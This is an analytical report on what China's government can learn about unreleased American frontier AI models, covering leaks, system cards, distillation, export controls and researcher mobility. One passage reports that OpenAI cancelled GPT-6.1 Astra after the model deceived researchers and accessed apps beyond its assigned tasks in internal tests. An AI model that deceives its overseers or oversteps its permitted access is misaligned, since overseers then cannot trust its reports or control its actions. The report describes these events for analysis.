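# What China's government can see of unreleased US frontier AI research, and what that means for export controls and secrecy

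## What would count as timely visibility into an American AI laboratory?

A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. These frontier laboratories usually use a new model internally before anyone outside can, and they keep much of what went into building it secret for longer. Chinese developers trail them by several months or more, as Kyle Chan told a US House committee in written testimony in April 2026. The US government wants to preserve that lead, chiefly by limiting the advanced chips that China can buy. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how much of the laboratories' private work reaches China's government, and how early.

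### What a laboratory keeps to itself

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers, including several leading Chinese ones, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The American frontier laboratories keep the weights of their best models private.

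An unreleased model is one the public cannot access, though it may be in daily use inside the laboratory. That stage commonly lasts months, according to Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that a company may keep a model inside for its whole life. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, use a wider category that covers any model doing privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. An outsider may therefore know a model well and still not know what its maker does with it.

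Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that improve AI models or make them cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, counts among them ways of training a model, improving it after its main training run, and running it more efficiently. Insights are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are very small. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like the one behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

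Laboratories also hold back their training data and plans, but even mundane figures can reveal those plans. Charnock and colleagues note that a competitor could learn from details of how a company divides its computing power that a new training run is under way, well before release.

Laboratories use that computing power, or compute, to train, test and run models. Researchers measure training compute in floating point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8 times, a year. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the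 algorithms that use it, has therefore grown about 14-fold a year, and an outsider who counted only chips would miss a good part of that growth.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This shortcut requires the teacher's outputs, so an outsider cannot normally distil a model that nobody outside the laboratory can query.

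Export controls are government limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The American controls relevant here apply mainly to AI chips. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department also imposed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company responded by shutting off access for everyone. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also legally counts as an export (a "deemed export"), so a conversation in a California office can fall under the rules.

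### Existence, capability, method, copy

An outsider can know about a private model at four levels. Existence means knowing that the laboratory has made an advance, and capability means knowing what the model can do. Method means knowing how the laboratory made the model, in enough detail to repeat the work. Copy means having the model itself, in practice its weights.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory finishes a model called Heron on 1 January and uses it internally to find security flaws in software. At the end of January an engineer mentions the name at a dinner, and another guest passes it on to an observer, who now knows that the model exists. By the end of February the observer has also obtained a slide of test scores showing that Heron finds flaws no earlier model could find, and so knows what it can do. The observer could now brief a minister on Heron but could not build it, because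 neither the dinner nor the slide revealed the training data, the training recipe or the compute behind the result, and the weights have never left the laboratory's servers.

Anthropic deliberately created much the same situation in 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company published detailed test results before releasing its Mythos model and disclosed a large jump in the model's cyber capabilities. Anyone who read them learned that the model existed and what it could do, but the disclosures didn't give anyone its weights.

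How much an outside observer can learn depends on the advance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some training tricks leave no trace in a model's behaviour, while the concept of a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering) was easy to notice and reverse-engineer. The levels are also not strictly ordered. A thief who takes the weights can run and adapt the model at once, but the weights reveal only some of the techniques behind it. Stealing the method provides no model to run, and the thief needs compute, data and skilled engineers to make much use of it, but can then apply it to successive generations of models.

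### When is visibility early enough?

Whether visibility is timely depends on what the observer wants to do with it. Arms control has long worked this way. During the Senate's debate on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, the CIA's deputy director said the aim was to catch any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary" (CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies a similar idea to nuclear material. Its glossary defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion of material and its discovery (copy hosted by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator). Where inspectors have not ruled out hidden facilities, that period should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components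 (IAEA text in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). This rule is based on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built the plants and tested the processes.

An observer of an AI laboratory might want to copy the advance, to defend against it, or to respond by diplomacy or force. One test covers all of these:

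*time to detect + time to understand + time to act < time the laboratory keeps its lead*

The window for timely visibility opens when the model first works and closes when the advance becomes public or someone has already used the lead, whichever comes first. Suppose the laboratory holds Heron for three months, and the observer takes one month to notice it and another to understand it. Suppose also, generously, that the observer has worked out the method by then. The figures below are invented and given in months.

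| What the observer wants to do | Time to act | Total | Before release at month 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the matter through diplomacy | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Patch its own vulnerable software | 1.5 | 3.5 | No, half a month late |
| Train an equivalent model | 3 | 5 | No, two months late |
| Steal the weights and run them | 0.25 | 2.25 | Yes |

The same glimpse of Heron would come early enough for diplomacy but too late for copying by training. It might come in time for the use of force, if the means were ready. For defence, timeliness is a matter of degree, because a month of patching protects some systems even if the job is unfinished. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) calls the interval before release an "adaptation buffer", which American cyber defenders could use to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. A foreign observer gets only the part of the buffer that remains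 after it notices the model.

Theft of the weights reverses the answer on copying because it removes the training run, but only if it happens early. AI Frontiers argues that a country that wants to move from fast follower to the leading edge would have to take the internal model while it is new, since a thief who waits for the public release gets a model that is no longer at the frontier. Advance knowledge can also reverse the answer. An observer who had the recipe and the chips to use it two months before Heron was finished could start a three-month run then and finish one month after the laboratory. A method that arrives too late for Heron may still arrive in time for its successor. If the laboratory needs six months to produce the next model, an observer who learns the recipe in month two and trains for three months finishes by month five.

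The right-hand side of the test is as uncertain as the left. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Longer secrecy would give a spy more time to succeed. But a laboratory that uses such a model to speed up its own research may build a better one long before any release, in which case three months of secrecy would overstate the time the observer has.

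### Who is looking

"China" can mean three observers here. A Chinese AI company has engineers who can tell what a technique is worth, and some chips to test it on. A Chinese intelligence service, above all the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian one, can recruit insiders and break into networks, but its officers may not recognise which of ten thousand stolen documents matters. The leaders who make the decisions can negotiate, spend or threaten, but they depend on what others choose to tell them. What counts as timely differs for each of the three, and information passes between them slowly, if at all.

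*Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) makes a related distinction between monitoring, which means gathering information, and verification, which is a political judgement. Ifft considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The equivalent here would be an MSS officer having Heron's test scores in February but no one with authority acting on them until May. Policymakers' interest also matters. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, an accurate report about an unreleased American research model might get less attention in Beijing than Americans would expect.

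The three do talk to each other. According to Compliance Week, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 about restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. This is evidence that officials discuss the firms' own models with them, but not that the firms hand over what they learn about American models. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, would treat distillation by companies, theft and sabotage as one coordinated campaign, but each case needs its own evidence of coordination.

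The US government has a similar problem. In The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney warn that Chinese hackers could come to know more about labs' internal models than American national security leaders do.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

Most of what the public knows about spying on laboratories comes from operations that failed or were eventually noticed, so known cases set only a minimum for how much theft has occurred, and they probably over-represent clumsy thieves. An undetected theft leaves the same public record as no theft, so a thin record does not show that Beijing sees everything. Even when a breach is known, outsiders may be able to conclude little about it. In 2023, an intruder breached OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how the company's researchers design models.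 AI Frontiers reports that the intruder had no known ties to a foreign government, which leaves open whether anyone ruled such ties out.

Both accusers and the accused also have something to gain. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using thousands of accounts to distil its Claude models. Anthropic also argues publicly that chip controls on China have worked and that the United States must stay ahead. The accusation may well be true, and Anthropic can see the account activity, but the accusation also supports a policy that holds back Anthropic's competitors. The accused developers have an equally clear interest in denying it, because an admission would invite sanctions and make their engineering look less impressive. A laboratory that has lost something may prefer to keep quiet to avoid worrying its customers and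 investors.

Four grades of evidence help to keep these claims apart:

- A court finding is a verdict, a guilty plea or a judgment. It is the firmest grade and often the narrowest: proof that an engineer took files is not proof that an intelligence service read them.
- An official allegation comes from a government, in an indictment, a sanctions notice or a public assessment. The Justice Department's 2020 accusation that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei used stolen trade secrets began as one. Officials may hold secret evidence, but no court has yet tested the claim.
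- A company statement, such as Anthropic's about distillation, often rests on logs that only the company can check. Statements by Chinese companies about how they trained their models belong here too.
- An expert estimate is a judgement from partial information. RAND's 20 participants rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers of every level of skill, which concerns what could happen and is no count of what has.

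A news report takes the grade of whoever supplied the claim, and so does a think-tank paper that repeats it.

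## What do American laboratories reveal themselves, and how soon?

Anyone in Beijing can read what American laboratories publish and what newspapers print about them. Espionage and recruitment add to China's knowledge only where they supply something this public record lacks, or supply it sooner. Three of the five models below have a known internal start date, and the public learned what those three could do between one and ten months after it. The laboratories kept the weights of all five private.

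| Model | In use or in development inside | Existence public | Capability public | Method public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | No later than 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | Withheld |
| o1 (earlier "Q*") | By November 2023 | November 2023 | A hint in November 2023, the rest in September 2024 | Withheld at release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 26 March in outline, 7 April in detail | Withheld |
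| OpenAI's mathematics model | No public date | September 2026 | September (claims), 6 October (manuscripts) | A few hints |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public date | Late September 2026 | Rough outline only | Withheld |

These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because the table leaves out any model or technique that a laboratory has never revealed, however long the laboratory has had it.

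In the simplest case, OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. Training ended in August 2022, according to the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and the release came on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). Some outsiders knew about the model earlier, because OpenAI began recruiting external testers in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50 experts. At launch, OpenAI published exam results, including a score around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

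OpenAI did disclose that its engineers had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Knowing that such predictions work would help a rival decide whether to pay for a huge training run, even if the rival lacked the infrastructure OpenAI used to make them.

### What Q* and o1 told competitors

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who described a letter from staff researchers warning the board of a powerful discovery. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email after Reuters contacted the company, and the system could reportedly ace basic mathematical tests. Other accounts soon disputed the story.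 A Hong Kong newspaper also ran it, under the headline *Before CEO Altman’s firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough*, so readers there could learn the project's name without an inside source.

Altman's remarks that autumn, several of which The Decoder collected, were hard to interpret. After an anonymous leaker posted in September that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence internally, Altman repeated the line on Reddit, then edited his message to say he was only picking up the meme. In early November he said language models needed another breakthrough. On 16 November, shortly before his dismissal, he told a summit audience that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back the frontier. In hindsight the last remark looks like the real hint, but an analyst at the time had no good way to pick it out from the others.

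OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research treats Q* as the start of that work, and in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* he counts ten months of secrecy. The leak had revealed that Q* existed and a little of what it could do. Outsiders knew little about the method beyond the name, from which some guessed that it combined Q-learning, a way of training by trial and reward, with A*, a search algorithm. That guess was at best half right, since Shlegeris credits reinforcement learning (also training by trial and reward) applied to a chain of thought, the written form of a reasoning model's intermediate steps.

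Rivals seem to have gained little from the rumour. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the technique. This is hearsay, but it would mean that the technique stayed secret through ten months of press coverage and that OpenAI overestimated how much had leaked. If so, a laboratory's own view of what its competitors know deserves some suspicion, whether it claims that its secrets are safe or that they have been stolen.

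Competitors learned more from the release than from the leak, although OpenAI did not explain how it trained the model. Engineers elsewhere could now query o1 and study its behavior. They could also see that the results were good, which gave their managers a reason to devote compute to the idea. The effects of the added information and the added motive are hard to separate. Chinese developers later built their own reasoning models. If a Chinese intelligence officer had reported Q* accurately in November 2023, the report might well have changed nothing, because it would have included neither the training method nor proof that the method was worth pursuing.

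### How Mythos became known

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview by mistake before it disclosed the model deliberately and at length. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Thirty days later, on 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that a draft announcement had been in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic's web publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting, and close to 3,000 unpublished files had ended up there. Two security researchers, one at the firm LayerX and one at the University of Cambridge, had found the material independently.

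The draft named the model and said that training was complete. It described a new tier of model, larger and more expensive to run than Anthropic's Opus models, with dramatically higher scores in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also described a plan to give cyber defenders access first. The model's existence and rough capabilities therefore became public at the same time. When asked, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a new model, so this case does not depend on anonymous sources.

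For an attentive observer, the delay was at most thirty days. It is unclear how long the draft had been exposed before the two researchers found it, and a foreign service that routinely searched the laboratories' web servers could have read it earlier. Early-access customers already had the model. Laboratories also show unreleased work to prospective customers, and the same store held plans for a retreat in England where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

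*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes another slip, which came five days after the first report. The tool, Claude Code, is a program that lets developers use Anthropic's models. A competitor would learn something about building such products from its source code, but the code contains neither a model's weights nor the recipe for training one.

Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Shlegeris puts the gap at one month, which fits the accidental leak better than the official disclosure. The card runs to more than 200 pages, most of them on tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. It describes the training data and process in a few generic paragraphs, which mention web data, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models, and then further training. A careful competitor might still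 have noticed that Anthropic attributed the model's unusual gains to factors other than AI speeding up the company's research.

In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it described as two configurations of a new model (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone following the press had more than two months' warning, enough time to start patching vulnerable software or raise the matter with Washington. The press reports were of little help in building an equivalent model because they did not reveal the training method.

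### Announced but withheld

OpenAI has sometimes announced a model's abilities long before releasing it. In July 2025 it said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points. It did not disclose the model's architecture or the cost per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*.

OpenAI disclosed much more in 2026. In September it claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Later that month it claimed the model had resolved more than 100 other open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If that timing is accurate, the public heard about the capability within weeks of its appearance, sooner than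 it heard about Mythos. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an evaluation in which it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

Any competent mathematician, in China or elsewhere, can read and check a proof, whereas a private model's test score has to be taken on trust. OpenAI had also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Checking had barely begun when the first errors turned up. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error and revised fourteen more. The evidence of capability is therefore strong in places but still provisional as a whole.

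OpenAI disclosed much less about its method. It did not release the model's name or the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It did publish shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, along with compute estimates that show an average result using about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A competitor could infer that the ability comes more from the model itself than from an elaborate arrangement of agents around it. That narrows what the competitor needs to investigate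 but does not reveal how the model was trained. OpenAI says it is working to release the model but has given no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI cancelled it. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to handle tasks without human help much better than GPT-6 Astra. But in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes this account to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) says the New York Times also reported the cancellation. A newspaper reader in Beijing could learn of the model's existence, its general strengths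 and a serious fault in it, even though OpenAI had no plans to sell it.

An announcement can also mislead. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July (Fortune, 2026). An analyst who had recorded the May announcement as an American advance would have needed the August press coverage to correct that record.

### The regular channels

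Laboratories now routinely report their models' capabilities in system cards. The card published with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 compares their cyber performance with that of earlier models and draws on testing by METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the card, Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low. Most figures in system cards are the companies' own claims, though outside testers check some of them.

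A company normally publishes a model's card when it releases the model, or later. Fortune (2025) reported that Google published a simplified six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model publicly available in March 2025. The Mythos Preview card was an exception, the first that Anthropic had published without making the model generally available. Even a company-wide risk report can omit a private model. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the company's latest risk report was still Opus 4.6.

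Legal duties have not filled this gap so far. As Shlegeris describes it, a California law, SB 53, requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from internally deployed models. These reports aren't public, so China's government would see them only if someone passed them on or stole them. A report could also arrive almost three months after internal use of a model began.

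When a lab's private models cause trouble on someone else's servers, the lab loses control of when the public hears about them. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused some development for two weeks. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported this, along with OpenAI's statement that Astra itself had no part in the breach.

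### The retreat from publishing methods

American laboratories used to publish their methods in research papers. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, but by 2023 OpenAI would not disclose even GPT-4's size.

Google DeepMind was slower to restrict publication. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that seven current and former DeepMind scientists had described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers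 also said the company held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These last cases suggest that DeepMind acted out of commercial and diplomatic caution as well as to protect its techniques.

DeepMind may have changed its rules since then. The documents that laboratories released in 2026 are better evidence of current practice, and they also withhold methods. Anthropic published hundreds of pages about how Mythos Preview behaves but very little about how it made the model. OpenAI published hundreds of proofs but did not release the prompts. Compared with the years before GPT-4, outsiders now learn a great deal about capability but have to work out the method from the finished model, from open-weight developers' papers, or from people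 who know it.

When several companies know a method, it stays secret only until one of them reveals it. Shlegeris gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide training compute between a bigger model and more data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the laws before DeepMind published them and ended the secret for all three companies.

### How much an insider knows in advance

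Shlegeris has tried to estimate the whole gap between what laboratory staff and outsiders know. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier laboratory, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that showed everything he would know *n* months from now. He said he would be indifferent between them if *n* were about 2.5. That was close to the median view of the laboratory staff he had asked, though he would like someone to run a proper survey.

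Shlegeris reached the figure by judgement, after weighing three kinds of information. He thinks insiders have the largest advantage over outsiders in knowledge of safety practice, such as how companies train a model's character and what problems they meet. Their advantage is smaller on capabilities, because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing. He ranks algorithms and architecture last. He doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind, and he thinks most technical secrets matter little for safety.

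The figure does not apply directly to Beijing. Shlegeris was valuing information that helps make AI go well, and he has friends in the laboratories and a steady supply of gossip. A Chinese official without such friends would start out knowing less. A Chinese engineer would also rank the three kinds of information differently, since the training details that Shlegeris puts last are the ones that would help build a model.

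Some commenters on Shlegeris's post disputed his low opinion of the secrets themselves. One believed that laboratories had kept many trade secrets from public research, and that far more knowledge flowed between laboratories than from them to open-source developers. Staff also work on promising ideas for years before a laboratory knows they will succeed. The commenter could not reconcile this with the laboratories' small lead over open models, and suggested that distillation might explain more of the open models' performance, that those models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. Each explanation has different implications for China. If distillation is the explanation, for example, Chinese developers could be close behind on finished models but well behind on methods.

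Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink in the near term and then perhaps to widen sharply. A company whose AI systems speed up its own research could get far ahead of its rivals. It would then feel less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for internal use, while gossip might stop. Each month would also contain more progress, so if research went twice as fast, 2.5 months of foresight would cover as much progress as five months does now. Regulation, or pressure from employees after a visible accident, could instead narrow the gap.

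Events in 2026 complicate the near-term part of this forecast. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its cyber abilities, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Neither company needed to be far ahead of its competitors to keep a strong model internal, and the press reported on both models anyway.

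## What knowledge travels with researchers?

System cards leave out how a laboratory trained its model, but the people who trained it know, and they change jobs. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher can resign from one laboratory and start at its rival the following week, or take a job at a laboratory in Beijing.

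### What a leaver can take

A departing researcher can't lawfully take code, documents or weights. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets, had copied files. But researchers may use what they learned on the job as long as they don't violate their former employer's intellectual property, according to Shawn Wang, who co-hosts a podcast for AI engineers, in Schneider and Hauser's *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (2024).

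Much of what they learned is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that a person can use but can't fully write down. An engineer who has managed training runs on thousands of chips may be able to tell from an odd bump in the error curve whether to wait or restart. A senior researcher has a sense of which ideas deserve scarce compute and which only look good in small tests.

A researcher's knowledge of what failed can be as valuable as knowledge of what worked. Suppose a team has 20 plausible ideas for improving a training run, only one of them works, and each takes a week to test. If the team tests them in random order, it will need 10.5 weeks on average to find the one that works. A new colleague who remembers that 15 of the bad ideas failed elsewhere cuts the list to five and the average search to three weeks, without naming the idea that works. That saving would help a company short of chips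 most. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Engineers may be less free than they assume to use what they remember about a former employer's failed experiments. The official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law behind California's statute, says that expensive research proving a process will not work can be valuable enough to protect. The former employer would still have to show that someone used the knowledge, and skipping an experiment leaves little evidence.

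People can also be more useful than documents. Jordan Schneider asked Wang whether a state that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's email for a few months would have all it needed. Wang thought not, because much of the expertise lies in running very large clusters of chips, and some of it is specific to the data centre Microsoft built for OpenAI. A written recipe describes what worked on that equipment, and a Chinese company with different chips would have to adapt it. Someone who understands why the recipe worked can do that. This advantage disappears for the very small insights that RAND's workshop had in mind, which someone could explain in a phone call.

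One researcher rarely knows the whole method. Alessio Fanelli, Wang's co-host, pointed out that a frontier model needs experts in algorithms, systems and hardware, so a researcher who leaves with a brilliant idea may lack the colleagues to implement it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, yet he thought their models had reached only the level of GPT-3.5 at the time of the conversation. Anthropic has long since caught up. Some of the team at the French company Mistral had worked on Meta's Llama model, and he rated Mistral's model as better for its size than Llama.

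### How quickly it goes stale

A recipe becomes outdated quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, on average, up to 2023. At that rate, if nobody improves a leaver's recipe after the resignation, then after *t* months it needs roughly 2^(*t*/8) times as much compute as the best current one. That is about 1.7 times after six months, 2.8 times after a year and 4.8 times after eighteen months. The real penalty should be smaller, because a competent new employer would keep improving the recipe.

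Fanelli similarly argued that anyone who stole GPT-4 in 2024 and got it running would already be two years behind, because the model had finished training in 2022. Skill in running clusters or choosing experiments stays useful longer because it also applies to the next model.

A researcher's move to a new job is a slow way for a government to learn about an unreleased model. The researcher has to negotiate, resign, relocate and settle in, and by then the laboratory may have released the model. A call from a current employee would be much faster, but it would breach the employee's contract and might be a crime.

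### Gossip and job moves among American laboratories

American rivals get the first chance to learn most of this knowledge. When Schneider asked how unpublished work gets out, Wang said that people who studied or worked together talk at San Francisco parties. Some ideas then become public. George Hotz, a well-known hacker, revealed on Wang's podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model work on any given input. Wang also said that companies sometimes hear of a good idea, rename it and publish it as their own.

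Senior researchers often change companies, and they take their knowledge of whole research programmes with them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in August 2026 that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, had left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve their successors. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from job candidates.

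Each move adds people who could pass a secret on. Suppose anyone who knows a training trick has a one in 1,000 chance each month of passing it to someone in China, independently of the others. If 50 people at one laboratory know it, the chance that it gets out within six months is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 percent. If gossip and hiring have spread it to 500 people in several companies, the chance rises to about 95 percent. The numbers are invented and real leaks aren't independent, but the example shows why a laboratory with good discipline can still lose a secret through its competitors.

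Not everything spreads through gossip. If Shlegeris heard correctly, the method behind o1 stayed inside OpenAI for ten months. Knowledge also flows from smaller companies to larger ones. Epoch AI therefore doubts that gossip, hiring and reconstruction from public clues can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

### Where researchers trained and where they went

A much-quoted figure on Chinese researchers in America comes from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. The report covers researchers with papers accepted at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions that year. Among those at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, up from 27 and 31 percent three years earlier, according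 to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*.

The sample behind these figures includes professors and students and leaves out engineers who don't publish, so it doesn't represent the staff of the frontier laboratories. Nor can citizenship be inferred from a first degree, since someone who left Beijing at 22 may well be an American citizen by 40.

Most Chinese AI researchers who settled in America have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, more than half of them for the largest technology firms.

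Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models in the world, so even a 10 percent return rate can include someone who builds a serious competitor.

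A different approach is to start from a successful Chinese company and look back at where its people trained. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had only Chinese ones and 80 had an American one.

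The authors conclude that America trains researchers who then leave, but their sample can't show how many leave. Everyone in it wrote a paper for a company in Hangzhou, so most would be expected to live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's method is better for estimating how many leave because it starts with people who were in America and follows them over time.

The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors are mainly universities and hospitals. Google appears once, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear at all. This suggests that DeepSeek's authors drew more on Chinese training and open academic research than on the private work of American laboratories.

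The underlying data have problems. They come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of publications, which would miss someone who worked at OpenAI without publishing. OpenAlex also seems to mix up people with the same name. The listed affiliations include Pfizer and a cancer centre, which are odd for a language-model team. The data also list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, but according to published accounts, he studied at Zhejiang University and ran investment funds in China.

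### Returns in 2025 and 2026

More Chinese researchers have returned to China recently. The Business Times' *归国者* ("The Returnees") cites an analysis by The Economist of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad. The share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because they followed one group that had already settled, while The Economist compared successive groups of authors. The change is smaller across science and engineering as a whole. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* puts the share of Chinese science and engineering doctorates still in America after five years at about 83 percent in 2023, down from more than 90 percent.

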